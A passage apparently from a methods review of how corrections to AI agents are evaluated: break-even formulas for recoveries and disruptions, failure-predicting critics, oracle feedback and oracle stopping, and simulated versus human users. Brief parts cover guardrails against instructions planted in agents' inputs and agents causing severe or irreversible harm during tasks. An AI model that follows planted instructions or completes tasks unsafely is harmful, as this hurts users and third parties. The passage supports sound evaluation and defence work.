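| Net gain | +20 tasks (+10 points) | −10 tasks (−5 points) |

The break-even failure rate is 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent. The correction fixed 40 per cent of failures in both columns, but in the second it left users worse off.

Two models in Zhang's results had the same recovery rate, 35.0 per cent, but revision raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. Llama-3.1-8B, revising its answers to mathematics problems, repaired 381 of 1,089 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of 230 right ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B, revising its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, repaired 122 of 349 wrong answers and spoiled 159 of 2,921 right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points, even though its disruption rate was much lower (5.4 per cent, against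 19.1 per cent for the smaller model). Zhang tested 29 models on three benchmarks, and revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

The more often an agent already succeeds, the harder it is for a correction to raise its success rate. Reitich points out that r, the share of failures repaired, must be more than 3 times d, the share of good runs spoiled, when the agent succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and more than 19 times d when it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, a correction that spoils more than one in 19 good runs lowers the success rate even if it repairs every failure.

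It helps to split r and d into what the detector does and how the agent responds. If only flagged runs receive the correction, then, apart from chance differences between runs,

r = (share of failing runs flagged) × (share of those repaired)

d = (share of good runs flagged) × (share of those spoiled)

If a detector flags 80 per cent of failing runs and 20 per cent of good ones, and the agent changes its result half the time after a flag, then r is 0.4 and d is 0.1, the values used above. Cutting false alarms to 5 per cent of good runs lowers d to 0.025 and the break-even failure rate from 20 to about 6 per cent. Urging the agent more strongly to change course is less promising. Zhang tried five revision instructions with 11 models on the reading questions, and the more forceful ones added more disruptions than recoveries. Even the neutral instruction, which did best, lowered accuracy on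 average.

The table holds r and d fixed while p changes, but in practice all three may change together. Reitich gave the model Llama 3.2 solutions to 500 arithmetic problems worked by another model, Mistral. Mistral's solutions repaired 40 per cent of Llama's wrong answers and spoiled 27 per cent of its right ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, they repaired 80 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 6 per cent of its right ones, and accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. Rates measured on one sample of problems predicted the results fairly well on new problems with the same mixture of easy and hard ones, but could fail when that mixture changed. A developer who wants to use the break-even formula should therefore measure r and d on tasks like those the agent will get.

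### Accurate prediction without prevention

Vasudev and colleagues applied this formula to agents in the middle of a task. Their critic, the small model that predicts failure, was a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and other tools. On held-out tasks its AUROC was 0.936. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing example gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test used 1,372 examples from only 21 tasks, so the estimate is less precise than the number of examples suggests.

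Three agents then did each task in HotPotQA, GAIA and ALFWorld (a simulation of household tasks) with and without the critic. The critic could intervene up to three times per run, whenever its predicted probability of failure exceeded 60 per cent. Vasudev and colleagues tested both their corrections (undoing the last action and adding a warning) with raw and calibrated probabilities. Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for instance, about 70 per cent of the cases given a 70 per cent probability of failure do fail.

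The table gives each agent's baseline success rate, followed by the range of changes across the four versions in percentage points.

| Agent | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%; −7.3 to −2.3 | 18.9%; −10.0 to −4.4 | 5.8%; +1.1 to +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%; −3.6 to 0.0 | 34.4%; −11.1 to −3.3 | 14.7%; −1.3 to +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%; −29.3 to −25.5 | 46.7%; −34.5 to −30.0 | 16.1%; −0.8 to +0.5 |

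Most of these changes are too small for the study to detect reliably. With two or three runs per task, it could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. Only MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA and GAIA and Qwen's losses from warnings on HotPotQA are large enough. Qwen's best gain on ALFWorld, 2.8 points, had a one-sided p-value of 0.014. If that figure isn't already adjusted for the four versions tested, a Bonferroni adjustment raises it to 0.056.

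#### The 74 per cent threshold

GLM-4.7 fails 85.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks without help. Vasudev and colleagues compare this with a break-even threshold of 74 per cent and conclude that the critic should not hurt performance, which roughly matches the results. They use the threshold derived above, d/(r + d), but 74 per cent seems to be the value for MiniMax, because it fits the rates they list for that agent (r = 0.12, d = 0.35). The rates they list for GLM-4.7 (r = 0.25, d = 0.15) give about 37 per cent. Their conclusion about GLM-4.7 still holds, since 85.3 per cent is above both thresholds.

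A larger problem is that the counts behind the listed rates don't match the success rates. The counts for GLM are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions in 323 runs on HotPotQA and GAIA. That would be a gain of 14 points, but the study found no gain. The counts for MiniMax are 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but it fell by more than 25 points.

The study's other results allow a better estimate for HotPotQA. Vasudev and colleagues calculated what would happen if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail. That gain equals p·r, and subtracting the actual change leaves (1 − p)·d. For the version that undoes actions with calibrated probabilities, this gives:

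| Agent | Failure rate p | r | d | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 47% | 81% |

These rates imply about 7.5 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax, close to the 7.3 that Vasudev and colleagues give elsewhere. All three agents fail less often than their break-even rate, as they must if the correction lowered their success. When p, r and d come from the same runs, the formula holds by definition. It can be used to predict only when rates measured in one set of runs are applied to another.

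The study has one such test, a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The failure rate was 89 per cent, r was about 12 per cent and d was about 56 per cent. The threshold was therefore 82 per cent, below the failure rate, so the correction looked worthwhile. On all 202 tasks the changes were positive, though small. But the pilot's figures are consistent with three runs of each task and only 16 baseline successes, 9 of which were lost. With so few successes, d could be anywhere between about 33 and 77 per cent. Even if r were known exactly, the threshold could then be anywhere between 73 and 87 per cent. Any small pilot has this problem when one outcome is rare. If an agent fails 10 per cent of the time, 50 tasks provide only about five failures from which to estimate r.

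Even when a model fails often, a correction can't help if it can't repair the failures. Vasudev and colleagues also had Qwen write software patches in a single attempt, with no chance to test or revise them. Qwen failed 90 per cent of the time, but one correction left its success rate unchanged and the other lowered it by 2.2 points.

#### How the critic did its damage

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent absorbs interruptions, because even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. That figure measures the possible gains but not the losses from inaccurate prediction. Apart from chance, a disruption can only happen when the critic raises a false alarm, interrupting a run that would have succeeded. MiniMax would have reached 68 per cent with perfect prediction, but it reached 38 per cent with the real critic.

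The AUROC of 0.936 measures how well the critic ranks examples, not how many false alarms it raises. A critic can rank well and still put far too many good runs above the 60 per cent threshold. In one set of Qwen's runs on 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic intervened three or more times on 78 questions, although the agent got only 42 wrong on its own. The agent had therefore answered at least 36 of the 78 correctly without help. Interrupting at random, at the critic's rate, gave 49.0 per cent success. Using the critic gave 51.0 or 54.7 per cent in different reports of the same version, so its choice of moments added little.

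The disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues examined all happened early, in runs where the baseline agent would have succeeded within its first two steps (numbered 0 and 1). For example, when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer at once, but the critic interrupted and the agent started a search. The critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 46.1 per cent of its HotPotQA runs with the critic, compared with 3.3 per cent without it.

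Vasudev and colleagues report that forbidding interventions in the first two steps recovers 2 to 3 points. Allowing interventions only after step 5 brought Qwen to 53.0 per cent on HotPotQA, still below its baseline of 57.0 per cent. On ALFWorld, where runs are usually long and most fail, waiting that long removed the benefit of intervening. Success was 4.3 per cent when interventions undid actions and 5.8 per cent when they gave warnings, against a baseline of 5.8 per cent.

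Calibration mainly reduced how often the critic intervened, by 71 per cent for GLM, 26 per cent for Qwen and 3 per cent for MiniMax. Success rates didn't clearly improve. On HotPotQA, GLM's success rate with undone actions went from 70.3 to 68.7 per cent and Qwen's from 53.3 to 54.7, both changes within the study's margin of error. On ALFWorld, Qwen did slightly better without calibration, because the calibrated critic intervened less in runs that were mostly going to fail anyway.

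More detailed feedback didn't solve the problem either. Replacing the stock warning with an explanation written for the situation raised Qwen's score from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent, still below its baseline, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7 to 24.7 per cent.

### Rounds, delay, money and attention

A correction often takes several rounds. Suppose that each round repairs a share r of the remaining failures and spoils a share d of the successes. A success rate of s then becomes s(1 − d) + (1 − s)r after the next round. With r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, an agent that starts at 60 per cent rises to 70, then 75, then 77.5, and approaches 80 without passing it. An agent that starts at 90 per cent falls to 85, then 82.5, and approaches the same limit. The limit is r/(r + d), the break-even point at which each round repairs as many failures as it creates.

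*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a ceiling of this kind for models that revise their own answers, and reports evidence that the rates stay roughly constant from round to round. An agent's rates are less certain to stay constant, because the agent remembers earlier warnings and may already have changed its surroundings.

The average number of rounds doesn't show whether the rounds were useful. *CyberCorrect* also reports how the answers changed in loops of up to three rounds. With Self-Refine, the result settled in 62.1 per cent of cases, some round made it worse in 18.3 per cent, and the model returned to an answer it had just abandoned in 11.2 per cent. A limit of three rounds would make the last group look finished when the model was only going back and forth between answers.

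Every check also takes time and money. In Fang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 Turbo on WebShop, InferAct took 4.1 seconds and cost 1.2 US cents per check, while asking the model directly took 1.2 seconds and cost 0.3 cents. That is little for one check before a purchase, but a guardrail that checked each of 20 actions at InferAct's rate would add 82 seconds and 24 cents to the session. The model is old and the prices have surely changed, but the total time and cost still grow in proportion to the number of checks.

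The user's attention may be the scarcest resource. Fang and colleagues let the simulated user review at most half of the tasks, and false alarms used up this quota first. On WebShop the quota was 136 reviews per round. The InferAct detector in the table above raised 53 false alarms there, which would leave 83 reviews for its 149 correct flags. The user would then not review 66 of the errors that the detector found, so the detector's recall of 82 per cent would overstate the share of errors that reach the user.

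### Weighing a purchase against a wasted click

Net gain weights recoveries and disruptions equally. Zhang gives a more general formula that subtracts λ times the disruptions and η times the computation used from the recoveries, although the experiments use only λ = 1 and η = 0. With η = 0, the break-even failure rate is λd/(r + λd). If r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 5 raises the break-even rate from 20 to 56 per cent. With λ = 5, the correction that gained 20 tasks at a 40 per cent failure rate scores 32 − 5 × 12 = −28.

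Errors also differ in severity. In 100 hypothetical shopping sessions, an agent makes 2 irreversible wrong purchases and 30 wasted clicks, with at most one error per session. A correction reduces the wasted clicks to 10 but raises the wrong purchases to 4, perhaps because the agent now hurries to finish. The error count falls from 32 to 14, but the user is worse off if one wrong purchase is worse than ten wasted clicks, which is obviously true for most purchases.

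*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives low, medium and high severity violations weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It measures risk as the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. If we rate a wasted click as low and the purchase as high, the risk in the invented example falls from 0.095 to 0.065. The correction still looks good because the scale counts the worst error only four times as much as the mildest. Average severity alone is misleading in the other direction, because a correction that removed 20 of the 30 clicks and changed nothing else would raise it from 0.30 to 0.38.

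Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are disastrous. The average then depends mainly on the rare disasters, which a small test may not include.

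Another approach is to rank errors by severity without giving them weights. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades each run by its worst action on a seven-level scale. The scale rises from no harm, through reversible and irreversible effects on the user alone, to effects on other people, grants of access and chains of escalating harm. In one test, a defence against planted instructions lowered the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48 to 40 per cent, while runs at the two worst levels rose from one to three out of 50. That rise could easily be chance, but the attack rate alone would not have shown even a large one. Because ranks cannot be added up, this method cannot determine whether a correction helped overall when mild errors fall and severe ones rise.

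Severity also has more than one component. *AURA-Eval* (2026) rates the permanence of an action separately from the sensitivity of its target, because an action such as permanently deleting cache files can be irreversible but nearly harmless. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) combine the two into three risk tiers for actions on websites. Adding an item to a cart is low risk, while sending an email or deleting an account is high risk. They trained a guardrail with 80 per cent overall accuracy and 76 per cent recall for high-risk actions, so it missed almost a quarter of those actions. They note that even 95 per cent recall would miss one high-risk action in 20.

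A correction can also make an agent safer but less successful at its tasks. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, separates safe success from unsafe completion, where the agent finishes the task but causes harm in the process. If a guardrail stops such an agent before it finishes, the stop counts as a disruption in a table of task success, even though the user may welcome it. Evaluators can capture both effects by filling in separate fourfold tables for task success and harm.

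A single number can therefore serve when the errors are similar and the user can undo them, as with wasted clicks and wrong search terms. When the errors include irreversible purchases, an evaluator should count those separately and state how many wasted clicks one purchase would have to count as for the verdict to change. In the invented example that number is ten, and readers can judge whether they would give a purchase more or less weight than that. But the separate count needs many runs, because a corrected agent that makes no irreversible mistakes in 100 independent sessions could still have a true rate as high as 3 per cent.

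## Feedback from a user who knows the right answer

The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested could predict failure but did not have the right answer, and its interruptions mostly did harm. InferAct, a system that Fang and colleagues presented at EMNLP 2025, decides when to stop the agent, but the feedback comes from a simulated user that has the right answer. We call this oracle feedback. In their study, the agent's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 30.0 to 47.7 per cent. An ordinary customer has less information than the simulated user, so a real shop might see a smaller rise.

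### How InferAct checks a purchase

InferAct shows a language model the agent's actions and observations, but not the user's request, and has it infer the agent's task. It then gives the model the request and asks whether completing the inferred task would also fulfil it. The check is one-way, so the inferred task can be more specific than the request but not less. For example, buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying just any vanity bench does not fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs.

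The critical actions that trigger the check are clicking "Buy Now" in WebShop and submitting an answer in HotPotQA. In ALFWorld, they are cleaning, heating or cooling an object and finishing the task. Since an ALFWorld agent may heat something halfway through a task, after a "no" from the model InferAct also checks whether the agent is at least on the right track, and raises a flag only if the answer is again "no".

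InferAct has two versions. InferAct-verb takes a plain true or false from the model, while InferAct-prob uses the probability the model gives to each answer, with a threshold tuned on 50 examples. Fang and colleagues compared both with five simpler detectors on the three benchmarks, running each detector on GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of benchmark and model.

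| Detector | How it decides | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InferAct-prob | Infers the task, then compares, with a tuned threshold | 0.66 |
| InferAct-verb | Infers the task, then compares, true or false | 0.62 |
| Multi-step evaluation | Rates each step and multiplies the ratings | 0.58 |
| Token probability | Uses the model's probability that the run is wrong | 0.56 |
| Token entropy | Flags runs about which the model is uncertain | 0.52 |
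| Direct prompt | Asks whether the run is correct | 0.49 |
| Self-consistency | Asks five times and takes the majority | 0.45 |

One of the two InferAct versions had the best macro-F1 in eight of the nine settings. The exception was ALFWorld with GPT-4-Turbo, where token probability scored 0.75 and InferAct-prob 0.72. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes raised issues that the task did not mention, such as whether an apple should have been sliced before heating. These count as false alarms in the benchmark, though some users might welcome them. Fang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the bigger ones weren't reliably better.

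### The correction experiment

An agent built on GPT-4-Turbo attempted 300 WebShop tasks, 300 HotPotQA questions and 134 ALFWorld tasks. When a detector flagged a run, the simulated user checked it against the right answer and gave feedback, and the agent tried again. This went on for three rounds.

Fang and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback. With binary feedback, the agent was told only that the run was wrong, and then reflected on its mistake before the next attempt. For written feedback, GPT-4-Turbo played the user. Its prompt contained the request, the product the user wanted and the agent's actions. GPT-4-Turbo had to write at most five sentences of specific, constructive feedback without directly telling the agent which product to buy. For HotPotQA the prompt contained the correct answer, and for ALFWorld a correct sequence of actions.

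In each round, the quota mentioned earlier limited the simulated user to inspecting about half of the runs, starting with false alarms. For comparison, Fang and colleagues also let the simulated user inspect every task without a detector. The table gives success rates in per cent after three rounds.

| | WebShop | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 30.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Binary feedback, best simpler detector | 33.3 | 61.7 | 72.4 |
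| Binary feedback, InferAct-prob | 35.7 | 61.7 | 73.1 |
| Binary feedback, every task inspected | 39.3 | 66.3 | 75.4 |
| Written feedback, best simpler detector | 42.7 | 69.3 | 81.3 |
| Written feedback, InferAct-prob | 47.7 | 70.7 | 85.1 |
| Written feedback, every task inspected | 57.0 | 80.6 | 87.3 |

The kind of feedback mattered more than the detector. On WebShop, switching from binary to written feedback with InferAct-prob as the detector added 12 points. Switching from the best simpler detector to InferAct-prob added 5 points with written feedback and 2.4 with binary. Fang and colleagues also report a margin of 10.4 points over alternative methods, but that figure matches the comparison with direct prompting, which did worst on WebShop with written feedback.

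Part of the gain did not depend on any detector. In some runs the agent got stuck and produced no result. These halted runs can be identified from the environment, and they went straight to the simulated user for feedback. They made up 28 of the 210 unsuccessful first attempts on WebShop, 60 of 128 on HotPotQA and 29 of 47 on ALFWorld. With InferAct-prob as the detector and written feedback, the agent recovered 27 ALFWorld tasks. Only 18 of its first attempts had finished with a wrong result, so at least 9 of the 27 recoveries must have started as halted runs. On HotPotQA the agent recovered 40 tasks, fewer than the 60 halted runs, so it is possible, though unlikely, that the detector contributed nothing. The differences between detectors are a better guide to what detection adds, because the halted runs were the same for every detector.

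#### A random half as the alternative

The experiment has no condition in which the user inspects runs at random. On WebShop, random inspection would on average reach more failures in the first round than either version of InferAct. A random half of the 272 finished runs would contain 91 failures on average. As calculated earlier, false alarms leave only 83 first-round inspections for real failures with the Llama-3 version, and about 78 with the GPT-4-Turbo version.

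This is mostly due to a harsh quota rule. If the user had gone through the flags in random order, 136 inspections would have reached about 100 failures with the Llama-3 version. That is still only nine more than in a random half of the runs, because a detector can add little when most runs fail.

InferAct looks much better on ALFWorld. Only 18 of the 105 finished runs had failed, and the Llama-3 version flagged 21 runs, including 14 of the failures. A user inspecting 21 runs at random would find between three and four failures on average. A detector is worth having for this kind of task because failures are rare and a user who checks every run wastes most of the effort.

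The user may also inspect slightly more than the claimed half of the tasks. The quotas equal half of the *finished* runs, and the halted runs seem to be extra. If so, the simulated user could see up to 164 of 300 tasks on WebShop, 180 of 300 on HotPotQA and 82 of 134 on ALFWorld in the first round, or between 55 and 61 per cent.

### Reminders, preferences and leaked answers

An instruction not to name the right product directly still allows feedback that depends on knowing which product is right. Suppose the agent has chosen the custom-sized shades. A real customer could reply "I asked for 66 by 66 inches", which only repeats the request, or "I don't want to drill into the window frame", which adds a preference that the request left out. But a customer could write "Try the pleated ones a little further down the results" only after finding the right product, and would then hardly need the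 agent.

How much such hints matter depends on the task. A person who asks a HotPotQA question doesn't know the answer, so they would lack nearly all the information that GPT-4-Turbo could add by looking at it, including whether the agent's answer is wrong. A WebShop customer can at least compare the product with what they wanted. In ALFWorld, someone who lives in the house may know where the soap is and could reasonably tell the agent.

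The published results don't separate the effect of useful reminders from that of leaked answers, but they do limit how large the effect of leaks could be. On WebShop, InferAct-prob gained 5.7 points with binary feedback and 17.7 with written feedback. The content of the written messages, beyond the fact that the run was wrong, therefore accounts for about 12 points, or two-thirds of the gain. It accounts for 9 of 13.4 points on HotPotQA and 12 of 20.2 on ALFWorld. Leaks could explain at most these amounts, and some of each surely came from legitimate feedback.

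Some evidence also suggests that the simulated user rarely gave the answer away outright. If it had done so often, the agent should have solved more tasks than it did, since it could simply have submitted the answers. After three rounds in which the simulated user inspected every task and wrote feedback, 58 of the 128 HotPotQA questions that the agent had not answered correctly at first were still unsolved, as were 129 of 210 WebShop tasks. Hints are harder to rule out, and Fang and colleagues do not describe filtering the feedback or counting how often it revealed too much.

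Other studies take more precautions. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) defines answer leakage as feedback that explicitly states the right answer, and masks the passages that do so. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also masks the final answer, but only where a pattern search finds it in full. By design, the filter leaves intermediate steps in place, so feedback that gives all but the last line of a solution could pass. In *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025), a study of coding models, the simulated user sees the full specification and a correct solution. The main safeguard, much as in InferAct, is an instruction not to leak the exact solution.

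In Jiang and colleagues' tests, written feedback helped more than binary feedback even when the final answer was masked. After up to ten attempts, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems with written feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than with binary feedback. On difficult science questions, the difference was 10.6 points. But on both sets the feedback model worked from the full solution, which a person who needed help with such a problem would not have.

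Some results are hard to explain unless the feedback contains much of the solution. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) simulated an expert programmer by having GPT-4o compare the model's code with correct reference code. They chose GPT-4o partly because it was the best at not leaking that code. With this feedback and compiler messages, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small model, went from solving 35.2 per cent of problems to 83.1 per cent over ten turns. The best known single-attempt score on the same benchmark was 51.1 per cent. The ten revisions account for some of the difference, but it seems unlikely that the small model found most of those solutions by itself.

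*ConvCodeWorld* also simulates a novice, who can only put compiler messages and test results into words and perhaps add some guesses. InferAct could be tested with a similar pair of simulated users, one who sees only the request and the agent's purchase, and one who also sees the right product. The difference in success would measure how much the extra knowledge helps. An evaluator could also move the information in the feedback into the original request. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, did this with a constrained writing task on which an earlier study had reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0 per cent after self-correction. The feedback prompt had contained clearer instructions than the original prompt. With those instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent at the first attempt, and self-correction lowered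 this to 75.1.

### Why the score could not fall

The InferAct experiment also used the right answer to decide which runs the agent had to repeat. If the detector flagged a correct purchase, the simulated user compared it with the right product and let it stand. The false alarm led to one inspection but could not turn a correct purchase into a wrong one, because the agent never received a correction for it. Using the right answer to decide when to stop correcting is called oracle stopping.

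In the fourfold table, oracle stopping sets the disruption rate d to zero. The net gain p·r − (1 − p)·d then reduces to p·r, which cannot be negative. The break-even failure rate d/(r + d) is also zero, so even a very bad correction looks harmless and a mediocre one looks useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in their experiments cannot fall, since the model only retries questions it got wrong.

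Without a user who knows the right answer, corrections could easily lose more tasks than they recover. InferAct-prob with binary feedback recovered 17 WebShop tasks over three rounds, but the Llama-3 version of the detector also flagged 53 of the 90 correct purchases. If the agent had received corrections on all 53 and changed 17 of them, about a third, to wrong purchases, the gain would have disappeared.

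#### The same flaw in earlier work

Huang and colleagues found this problem in 2023. Several papers had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them, but some of those papers had used the right answers to decide when to stop the review. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help, allowing up to two rounds of review. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

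| Model and benchmark | First answer | Reviewed, with oracle stopping | Reviewed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

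Every gain became a loss. The largest gain, on common-sense questions, is not even evidence that the model reviewed its answers well, because random guessing would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, so a model told that its choice is wrong has four left. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among those, with a second guess when the first was wrong, it would have corrected half of its wrong answers and scored 87.9 per cent, compared with its actual score of 89.7 per cent.

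Later results for self-correction without oracle stopping are less discouraging. In Zhang's tests, mentioned earlier, revising every answer did no harm in slightly more than half of the model-benchmark combinations. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper now seems too sweeping, but their criticism of oracle stopping still holds because it rests on arithmetic and applies to any model.

Oracle feedback is still useful for estimating how well an agent could do with excellent feedback. Jiang and colleagues used it this way and found that models often fail to act on good feedback. They estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. On the competition mathematics problems, even the best models remained 15 to 25 per cent below that level after ten attempts, and most of the remaining errors came from models not following clear and accurate advice. The 57.0 per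 cent on WebShop with every task inspected can similarly be read as a rough upper limit for this agent with this style of feedback. To forecast what customers would get, somebody has to run the loop with feedback from a person or model that doesn't have the right answer.

### Three people and 100 purchases

Fang and colleagues also tested InferAct with three real people, who gave written feedback on 100 randomly chosen WebShop tasks. The other conditions stayed the same. The agent completed 33 of the tasks on its first attempt.

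| Detector | Feedback from GPT-4-Turbo | Feedback from people |
|---|---|---|
| InferAct-verb | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| InferAct-prob | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| Token entropy | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| Token probability | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| Multi-step evaluation | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Direct prompt | 34.0 | 34.3 |
| Self-consistency | 34.0 | 34.3 |

People and GPT-4-Turbo did almost equally well. This does not settle the worry about leaked answers, because the three people apparently worked from the same instruction as GPT-4-Turbo, which includes the product that the user wants. The study shows that a person can write such feedback about as well as GPT-4-Turbo can, but not whether a customer who has never seen the right product could do so.

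The table also weakens the case for InferAct over simpler detectors. Three of them came within about four points of the better InferAct version and within about two points of InferAct-prob, a difference of two purchases in 100 tasks. Scores varied by only about one point between the three people, but that doesn't show how much they would vary between sets of tasks, and another 100 tasks could give a different order. The two InferAct versions did change order between the experiments. InferAct-prob beat InferAct-verb by 5 points on the 300 tasks and lost by 1 on these 100. Multi-step evaluation also went from 10 points behind InferAct-prob to 2 points behind, with GPT-4-Turbo writing the feedback both times.

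The study does support the conclusion that some detectors are too weak to be useful. Direct prompting and self-consistency led to only one more completed purchase, regardless of who wrote the feedback, because good feedback can't help if the user never sees the failed run.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

A person writing feedback on a single purchase, with the right product at hand, has little room to behave differently from a model, but a person in a conversation has much more. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of simulated and real users were scarce, but two 2026 studies have since made them for agents. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent has to follow a company's policies and make changes in a database while talking to a customer, who is normally simulated by a language model.

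Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most helpful one. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people or users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

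The simulated users made the agent's work easier. They offered details before the agent asked for them and wrote in full, polite sentences. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier took eight turns to give the information that GPT-4o gave in three.

In another example, a customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent finds the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer bluntly told the agent more than once that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right trip, and meanwhile told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. Zhou and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their general measures of how users react to errors count words and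 phrases in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. But a simulated user that accepts the wrong reservation gives the agent no correction, which is the opposite of the flaw in InferAct's simulated user.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. With simulated customers, the agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent, depending on which model played the customer. People then tried 18 tasks of varied difficulty, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50 per cent. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, so the overall difference was small. Within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, however, the two rates differed by an average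 of 15.1 percentage points.

The agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people on the tasks it never completed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on those it completed in three of five simulated runs. Some of this mismatch would appear even with a perfect simulation, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by just five runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has about a one in three chance of failing all five. The hardest group therefore probably includes tasks that the agent failed by chance, and these would look easier in any new set of runs. Repeating the simulated runs on the chosen tasks would show how much of the 15.1 points is due to this effect.

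That objection applies less to the difference between groups of people, because they all attempted tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A correction tested only with a simulated user could help one group but not the other, and the average would not show the difference.

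Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent and the customer alone in 40.0 per cent. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5 per cent and the customer in 62.2 per cent, because people misunderstood the task, were ambiguous or did only part of what the instructions asked. Customers who make such mistakes in their requests will probably make some in their feedback too. They might reject a correct purchase or ask for a change that takes the agent further from what they wanted, neither of which InferAct's simulated user could do.

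We can't estimate InferAct's gains with real customers by subtracting the 14 points between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent, because the tasks and the simulated user's role are different. But the design of the InferAct experiment makes it vulnerable to this kind of error. If a simulated user talks to the agent in both arms of an experiment, it may raise both success rates, and then much of the error cancels. In InferAct's first attempt, the agent has only the written request and no user to talk to, so if the simulated user is unrealistically helpful, only the corrected runs benefit.

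Better prompting may not be enough to make simulated users behave like people. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this made it less polite and less forthcoming, as they intended, but also more uncertain than people are. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, whereas people in different groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions change. When those tasks test corrections, the people should know only what a customer would know, and they should see some of the correct purchases.

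## Feedback written by a guardrail model

A guardrail model writes its feedback without access to the right answer, which InferAct's simulated user has. Experiments show that this feedback can keep the agent from following most planted instructions while still letting it finish the user's task. There is much less evidence that the feedback improves ordinary work, where many of the model's flags may be false alarms.

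### How DeAction handles an action

DeAction, the guardrail that Ning and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer, works in four steps.

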